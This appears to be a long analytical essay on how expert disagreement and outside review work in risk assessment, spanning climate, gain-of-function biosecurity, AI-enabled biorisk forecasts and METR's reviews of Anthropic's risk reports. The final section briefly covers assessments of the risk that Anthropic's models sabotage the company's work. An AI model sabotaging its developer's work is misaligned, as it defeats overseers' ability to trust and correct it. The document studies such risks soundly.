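Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four bands, and p is the expected share for each band (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert's shares would differ from the expected ones by at least this much by chance.

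| True answers in each band | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Boris | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Boris's ranges were much too narrow, since half of the true answers fell outside them. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower, more informative ranges. If that second score were the same for both, Anna's weight would be about 4,500 times Boris's. In practice, organisers usually set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it, such as Boris.

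*Structured expert judgment*, a 2015 post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, argues for a formal method of this kind. Experts are bound to disagree when uncertainty is large, and any one expert's view will suit some interested parties better than others. An official who relies on a single favourite expert therefore invites accusations of bias. The post treats the choice of method as a way to agree on a procedure before anyone knows whose side it will favour.

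CCSP notes that other specialists in decision-making aren't persuaded that experts should be weighted by their performance on test questions. It also warns that an outlier may be right about the physical world while everyone else is wrong. Performance weighting can protect an outlier who does well on the test questions, but only if skill on those questions carries over to the question that matters. Test questions about past ice loss at least concern the same kind of thing as forecasts of future ice loss.

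Suitable test questions are harder to think of for Carlsmith's reviewers. Questions about AI benchmarks would test knowledge relevant to timelines, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. Performance weights could still identify a reviewer who is wildly overconfident about everything, but they would be a poor reason to prefer one reviewer's estimate of disempowerment to another's.

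### The EPA's review of the social cost of carbon

The EPA commissioned outside experts to review its 2022 draft update of the *social cost of greenhouse gases*, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne. Each expert wrote separate answers to the agency's *charge questions*, the points on which it wanted advice. These covered the steps of the calculation: future population, income and emissions, the resulting warming, the damage it does, and how much to discount later harm. The agency published the reviews and its replies.

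The reviewers generally welcomed the draft as a much-needed improvement. They mainly suggested further work on kinds of damage that the estimate still omitted, and the EPA left much of this to future updates. As with the ice sheets, leaving out a kind of damage counts it as zero. The reviewers advised on methods instead of giving their own dollar figures, so there is no table of rival estimates like the one for Carlsmith's reviewers.

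The EPA's final report, from 2023, still shows how much the disputed discount rate matters. Its central estimate was $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, with $120 at a higher rate and $340 at a lower one, nearly a threefold difference. Economists disagree about discounting partly because they disagree about what people owe to future generations, which climate data can't settle. Showing the result for several rates lets readers apply their own view. Carlsmith's final premise, on whether losing power would be a catastrophe, could be handled the same way.

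### Halstead's climate report

John Halstead wrote *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 100,000 for the risk of human extinction from the direct effects of warming. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, mainly through war between major powers, was also around 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

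Halstead sent different parts of the report to different specialists. Peter Watson, a physical climate scientist, described the exchange as more collaborative than journal review, with a lot of back-and-forth. Halstead said that the reviewers mostly agreed with him and that he had accepted the vast majority of their proposed changes. He said his main disagreement was with the agricultural economist Keith Wiebe, about extreme warming and farming. He also said he may have had a more moderate disagreement with Danny Bressler about a study of the economic damage from warming.

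The reviews of Halstead's and Carlsmith's reports measured different things, so the disagreements over Halstead's may not be as minor as they sound by comparison. A specialist who checks the chapter on farming can approve every sentence without having an opinion on the chance of a great-power war. Halstead reported the reviewers' objections to particular claims but not their own estimates of existential risk, so nobody can tell whether those estimates would have been within a factor of ten of his.

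The sharpest criticism came from readers and concerned the report's structure. One commenter asked why the report never mentioned *cascading risks*, in which one failure sets off others, such as a drought that leads to export bans and then to unrest. Halstead answered that every effect of climate change is either direct or indirect, so covering both covers everything. He also thought that discussing cascades explicitly would not change his conclusions.

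His answer is logically correct, but an author can list every category and still underestimate how the items interact, just as a car owner can file a dead battery under "all other problems" and forget about it. When the commenter asked whether any reviewer had raised the overall method, Halstead replied that he "didn't get any of that". He later clarified that many people had read the whole report and were free to point out omissions, but that is different from asking someone to look for them.

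Several readers of *Climate Change & Longtermism* wanted to see the reviewers' comments, as they can for IPCC drafts. One wondered whether the reviewers had recommended publishing the report at all. Another praised Open Philanthropy for publishing outside reviews of some of its long reports and wanted more organisations to do so, despite the cost. Another proposed paying someone to spend one to three months looking for faults in the report.

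Halstead replied that journal review often fails too. He pointed to a peer-reviewed paper on climate catastrophe that attributed to the IPCC an 18% chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, although the IPCC's ranges imply a lower chance. The paper also misreported a study that had found a greater than 35% probability of exceeding a high-emissions scenario, claiming instead that the scenario was 35% more likely. These are fair criticisms of journals, but Halstead could make them only because the paper and its sources were public. Readers wanted the same chance to check his reviewers' comments.

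After a round of paid review, an unpaid reader was the first to point out publicly that Halstead had put the carbon stored in frozen Arctic soil at about 1 trillion tonnes, while the source he cited gave that figure only for the top three metres. The reader calculated that including deeper deposits brought the total to between 1.73 and 1.98 trillion tonnes. The correction may not alter Halstead's conclusion, since how quickly the carbon escapes matters more than how much there is.

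## What has expert disagreement shown in biosecurity assessment?

Biosecurity experts have disagreed by even larger factors than Carlsmith's reviewers. Two estimates of the risk from one kind of virus research differed by a factor of about 40 million, mostly because of different assumptions about how well safety measures work. More recently, researchers tested the disputed premise that AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Most forecasters had expected a large effect, but the experiment found no clear one. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

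### Two anonymous rounds on biological attacks

In 2015, Crystal Boddie and colleagues published a survey in *Science* about the threat from biological weapons. They used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, learn how the group answered, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. As Boddie explained in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, the 59 experts came from fields such as biology, public health, national security and veterinary medicine. One question was how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. After two rounds, the experts still disagreed widely about the threat, including about who was most and least likely to attack.

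Ten years have passed without a known large-scale biological attack, which counts against the higher estimates. Suppose one expert had put the chance of such an attack in that decade at 80% and another had put it at 5%. The first expert gave a decade without an attack a 20% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the outcome favours the second estimate by nearly five to one.

### One laboratory, two risk assessments

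The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility is a US government laboratory in Kansas for studying dangerous animal diseases. Before construction, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of an accidental release, and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the assessment. According to the council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the department could not commit construction money until the review was complete. The first assessment, in 2010, had shortcomings, so Congress ordered a new assessment and a second review on the same terms. Congress did not require the reviewers to approve either assessment.

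The 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory during 50 years of operation. The 2012 assessment put the chance at about 0.11%, some 640 times lower. The difference is even larger for a single year. If the yearly probability is *p*, the probability of at least one such escape in 50 years is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This comes to 70% if *p* is 2.4% and 0.11% if *p* is 0.0022%. The estimated yearly risk, *p*, fell by a factor of about 1,100.

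Part of the fall came from changes to the building. By 2012 the design was further along, and the department had strengthened it against hazards such as tornadoes. But the council's committee thought the department had also been too optimistic about human error and had underestimated how much infectious material could escape. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) points out that the 2012 assessment used a single failure rate for every kind of human mistake.

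The committee also objected to how the department handled events that depend on one another. Suppose each of two air filters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in a million. But if a technician also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of installing both wrongly, a double failure becomes about 100 times more likely.

The National Research Council still called the new assessment a "substantial improvement" because it was more quantitative and transparent. Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012) reported that the council also found it "inadequately characterizes the risks". The two judgements are compatible because a clear calculation makes doubtful inputs easier to find.

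Both assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts from their calculations. According to the National Research Council, the first also dealt inadequately with the special problems of maximum-containment work. The second postponed some planning until the laboratory was closer to opening, and the Council warned that this could leave some risks unmodelled. The committee examined the department's methods but did not calculate its own probability, so it concluded that 0.11% was too low without estimating by how much.

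### Lipsitch and Inglesby's dispute with Fouchier

Human error was also central to the dispute over gain-of-function research on influenza and coronaviruses. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work while its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered the risks (NSABB 2016).

That year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk. They multiplied the chance that a worker in a high-containment laboratory catches the virus, at least 0.2% per laboratory per year, by a 5–60% chance that the infection then spreads widely. The result was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work.

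The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this research, repeated the calculation for his own facility. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the government commissioned, notes that both estimates started from the same accident data.

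The table shows how Fouchier got from one figure to the other. It uses the upper end of each range.

| Fouchier's change to the calculation | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Orders of magnitude | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per worker | 14 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Allows for his laboratory's extra precautions | 10 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Vaccination prevents some infections | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6% |
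| Antiviral drugs prevent more | 5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Quarantine limits their contacts | 100 | 2.0 | 26% |
| The virus spreads less easily than a pandemic strain | 2 | 0.3 | 4% |
| All seven | 40 million | 7.6 | 100% |

The two factors of 100 make up more than half of the gap. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker about five to eight times less infectious, and only if the drugs worked and the worker received them in time. They found no data to support the factor for quarantine. Quarantine also depends on somebody noticing the infection, so if one infection in ten went unnoticed, even perfect quarantine could reduce the spread only tenfold.

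Several of Fouchier's other safeguards would fail in the same situation, because nobody gives antiviral drugs to a worker who seems healthy. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff who thought dangerous material was safe had moved it out of secure laboratories. The precautions in those laboratories could not protect people elsewhere. Fouchier's calculation therefore has the same weakness as the independent air filters, because it multiplies the benefits of safeguards that can all fail together.

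They also accused Fouchier of counting some safeguards twice. The 0.2% accident rate came from laboratories where many workers had vaccines and prompt treatment, so it already included much of the benefit of both.

Another objection was statistical. Fouchier inferred an infection rate below 1 in 70,000 because the records showed no viral infections in 70,000 worker-years. But if the true rate were 3 in 70,000, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the usual 95% upper limit is three times the one he used. The 70,000 worker-years also included people in laboratories with other levels of containment, and people who were allowed to enter but may have spent little time inside. Records from one US research institute, which counted hours worked, showed three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

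Some of Fouchier's adjustments were reasonable. His staff used sealed cabinets and worked in pairs when handling animals, and an average accident rate doesn't account for such precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the precautions deserved some credit, but they called the factor of ten "arbitrary" and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much credit to give. Fouchier himself had written that the size of the improvement was unknown.

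Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to laboratory animals would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also make the research less useful, because its purpose was to learn which natural viruses might cause a human pandemic. A funder comparing Fouchier's low risk estimate with the benefits he claimed would need to check that both assumed the same thing about how well the experiments predict human disease.

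Even a tiny risk per laboratory adds up when many laboratories do the same work. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance of at least one infection reaching the community if 30 laboratories worked for ten years. The chance is 0.03% with Fouchier's yearly accident rate of one in a million. It would be about 6% with Klotz's own guess of 0.02% a year for a very careful laboratory, and about 45% with Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. Klotz considered even 0.03% too high, given how many people a pandemic could kill, and doubted that all 30 laboratories would be as careful as Fouchier's.

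### Gryphon's commissioned assessment

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned an independent assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to inform the advisory board. The board had published a framework for the study in May 2015, according to a draft report by its working group (NSABB), so it had stated what it wanted before anyone knew the results. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board that the eight-month study measured how much riskier it was to work with modified viruses than with natural ones.

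The government had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the study, say too much data was missing to estimate it. They concluded that human error was the largest source of risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, and had to borrow most of their figures from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

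A comparison avoids part of this problem. If Gryphon's error rates were ten times too low for both modified and natural viruses, both risk estimates would be wrong, but the ratio between them would still be right. A ranking of risks was useful to the board, which eventually recommended extra oversight for only a small subset of the research. But a ratio can't show whether the research is safe enough to do. Ritterson and Casagrande thought the lack of absolute figures left this question unresolved and distracted people from the policy debate.

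Other people took absolute figures from Gryphon's work anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) attributes to it a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The paper then multiplies both figures by eight to account for deliberate misuse and research abroad, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. The upper figure is still 50 times the lower one, so the uncertainty about accidents is unchanged.

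Outside critics had little time to check Gryphon's work before the board met. Klotz had less than a month to review about a thousand pages, and *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter about accidents. The lack of comment on the other chapters is not evidence that Klotz approved of them.

Better records could settle much of the disagreement over accident rates. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, like the one US airlines have used since the 1970s. Near misses are common enough to tally even when disasters are rare. They estimated that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of one research institute's budget, could pay for major progress on such data. The advisory board recommended a database, but the White House guidance issued in 2017 did not address the problem.

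### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Recent disputes concern whether AI will let more people make biological weapons. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate has six inputs, including how many people have the relevant skills, how many of them would try, and how many deaths an epidemic would cause. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, much as Carlsmith's reviewers had.

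| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| If AI gives substantial help with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. Righetti's estimates and the median reviewer's differ by less than a factor of two, but the median reviewer's range for the present risk spans a factor of 100. Their agreement is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone knows, just as agreement among economic forecasters can hide great uncertainty. The reviewers may also have stayed close to Righetti's estimates because they were reviewing his report.

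A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

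Participants' answers about safeguards suggest that the risk depends heavily on policy. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. It was this low even though the test result on which the 1.5% estimate was conditional had already happened, and even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have had different opinions, the second may not have known about the test, or people may overestimate how much a future result will change their minds. An author who asks reviewers what would change their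 minds should ask them again once the answers are known.

### A trial with 153 novices

A written test can't show whether AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The researchers provided equipment and safety training but didn't teach participants how to do the tasks.

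Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). AI seemed to help with some of the work, however. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

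So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It provides stronger evidence against a very large effect. From these counts, the 95% range for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, had defined substantial laboratory help as enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The trial found no gain of this size, even though its tasks were simpler than making a virus.

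The participants' opinions were a poor guide to the result. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

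| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help and were too optimistic about beginners. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, perhaps because people forget how hard a familiar task once was. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

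The forecasters largely shared this error, so another round of opinion would probably not have revealed it. If the virologists had persuaded everyone else, the group would have agreed more closely and been further from the truth.

### How far the result moved the forecasters

Before the trial's results were known, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

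A small change in a forecast can be reasonable even after a surprising result. The forecasts covered accidents as well as attacks, and anyone who mainly feared skilled attackers or laboratory leaks had learned little from watching beginners. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best also gave a wide range of answers about outbreaks, so knowing how well novices do in a laboratory evidently isn't enough to determine how many people would attempt an attack or whether anyone would stop them.

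Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a fivefold benefit, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the others. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. That increase would matter to a government deciding what to spend on prevention, but it is much smaller than the original 200-fold disagreement. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. Experts in the institute's earlier study gave almost the same figure, 1.25%, when asked to suppose that half of non-experts could make a virus. The questions were different, but the similar answers suggest that typical forecasters in the two groups broadly agreed about how much such a capability would matter.

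The range of forecasts was notably narrower in the second survey. This can't all be attributed to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions. The institute could separate the two effects by showing the trial's results to one randomly chosen group and other people's forecasts to another. If the first group converged more, that would be good evidence that experiments reduce disagreement better than discussion does.

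Even without that comparison, the trial showed that most forecasters were wrong about a premise, and in which direction, which neither of Boddie's survey rounds could do. Testing that one premise took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. Other premises can't be tested in a trial at all, such as how many people would attempt an attack, or whether humanity would recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure.

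The result also dates quickly, because AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These may be underestimates, since participants in the institute's earlier study had expected AI to take more than five years to reach a level it reached within months. Repeating the trial with current models would test both the premise and the forecasters' revised views of it.

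## What do outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports add?

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their models pose little risk of catastrophe, and some let an outside organisation see unpublished material and judge the argument. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published three such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low but grew more critical of the reasoning. In May it decided that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Reviewers with this access can find mistakes that readers of the public report would miss. But a single reviewer who gives a verdict in words can't show how much other experts would disagree.

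### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from the company's models. One was automated research and development, in which AI systems speed up science so much that they upset the balance of power between countries or help create more dangerous AI. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research in any key field.

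This argument rested mainly on one premise about what the model couldn't do, so the evidence for that premise had to be strong. But Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer revealed its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

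For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with employees, and an internal review of the report. METR then graded the main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
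| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about what Opus 4.6 can't do, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

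METR called an issue "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but left the report's main conclusion standing, and "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but it was unsure whether the model's limits were enough to make the risk low, which is the step that connects Anthropic's evidence to its conclusion.

### The survey of 16 employees

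The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The answers therefore couldn't show whether Opus 4.6 was "far from" automating research, as the Risk Report's summary describes it, or fairly close. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

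METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five employees did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of these conversations.

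Contacting only those five could bias the result even if nobody pressured them. Suppose three employees answered too high because they misread the question, and three others answered too low for the same reason. Anthropic would correct the high answers but not the low ones, turning random noise into a bias towards low risk.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 employees were below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Anonymous 2 may also have misread one of Carlsmith's premises, but readers can see that reviewer's answer and judge for themselves.

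METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If 15 randomly chosen employees all reject a claim, up to 18% of their colleagues could still accept it, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but even if 1,600 employees had all chosen "<50%", the results wouldn't show whether they meant 40% or almost zero.

METR's experience with trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. The biology trial with 153 novices supports this doubt, since the participants' opinions were a poor guide to its result.

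### Two gaps in the reasoning

METR's other main objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. Progress in AI might still accelerate dangerously if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction.

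Anthropic also assumed that AI systems would automate AI research before other fields, so it treated AI research as an early warning for the rest. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI systems' performance with that of human experts in each field. METR did not investigate the assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

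Any careful reader of the Risk Report could have raised these two objections. The problems with the survey were harder to find, because METR learned from private correspondence what the exact questions were and that one employee had never answered. Finding such problems is the clearest benefit of giving a reviewer access to unpublished material.

### Agreeing with the conclusion for other reasons

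METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model can automate research. A reassuring staff survey might be 1.5 times as likely if the model can't as if it can, which lowers the probability to about 7%. Months of uneventful public use might be 20 times as likely if it can't, which lowers it further, to about 0.4%. The reviewer would then agree that the risk is very low, even though the company's own evidence, the survey, had changed the estimate only slightly.

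Evidence from public use is seriously limited because it arrives only after the company has released the model. The evidence that could reassure METR in April came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release Opus 4.6. There is also no such evidence for models that a company keeps to itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. A reviewer of that model would depend much more on the company's own evidence.

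METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original judged the Risk Report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, as METR expected, by explaining that one employee had not answered directly and adding that the survey question assumed only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. The updated version therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one. METR (2026) recommends the original to readers.

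Both versions reach the same verdict. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate, but they wouldn't make the survey better evidence.

### Three reviews by METR

Anthropic first tried this kind of review to prepare for duties that its own policy might later impose. In October 2025, it released an internal review and one by METR alongside a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

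| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| METR's view of the argument | Mostly clear, with a few issues | Several weak subclaims | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

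In October, METR found the evidence reasonably complete. It disagreed mainly about how much the tests could rule out, which only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. By March, METR (2026) wanted more analysis and experiments to support several steps of the argument. It was also more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR agreed, but it would probably have disagreed without the later evidence.

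Someone who read only the conclusions would have missed almost all of this. The trend is suggestive, though the May review concerned a different risk, and METR may have become stricter with practice.

The ratings are hard to compare. In October, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" and METR called it "low". They may have meant the same thing, or METR may have thought the risk was ten times higher. "Very low", like "likely" in the experiment with the EPA's advisers, can mean very different probabilities to different people.

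### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets out how outside reviews should work. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. Reviewers, their superiors and their organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic should also avoid teams whose success depends entirely on working with companies like itself.

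Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They must also say whether they disagree with any key claim and why. Anthropic doesn't require them to estimate probabilities. They see the report with almost nothing removed and comment on whether Anthropic was right to withhold material from the public version.

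Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's May review. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. Under the new rules, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

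Like Carlsmith's reviewers, these outside reviewers can't block a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, but METR took 52 days from getting the unpublished material to sending its final versions. Anthropic hopes eventually to get the full outside review before its board sees a report, but doesn't yet require this.

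An outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and if the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Under these rules, Anthropic could have published its February argument without any outside review, because it had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But METR thought Anthropic had supported that conclusion poorly. If the company wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the rules don't require the review that might catch the mistake.

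A model may soon cross the threshold. It can do so if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is close to a doubling, though its range is wide.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can partly make up for this weakness. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request a review of the August report. He thought it should at least request one next time.

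An outside review of the August report would have been useful. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low but not negligible" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating but rejected several of the arguments for it. He complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection without changing its conclusion, and he found some claims hard to assess as an outsider. The report includes a review by Claude, which shared one of his concerns, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it is not an independent reviewer.

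### What one reviewer can't show

Suppose that 70 of 100 qualified reviewers would reach METR's verdict on a report, 20 would reject the conclusion as well, and 10 would have no serious complaint. A company that picks one reviewer at random has a 20% chance of getting someone who rejects its conclusion. With three reviewers, the chance of getting at least one who does rises to 49%. After a single review, readers can't tell whether the reviewer's opinion is typical.

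METR's three reviews don't solve this problem, because one organisation wrote them all and a mistake in its approach could affect all three. METR also relied partly on its own tests when it agreed that the risk was very low. A reviewer who trusted those tests less might have read the same Risk Report and reached a different verdict.

Specialists can cover subjects that METR can't. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has written a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, on the website of a group called MCNAIR, cites SecureBio's report as a model for future reviews. In those reviews, an assessor would see all the unpublished data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions, and then publish a conclusion about the risk.

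The MCNAIR reviewers had only public evidence about Mythos 5.1, but their conclusion resembled METR's in May. They agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic had relied too much on subjective judgements by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its decision.

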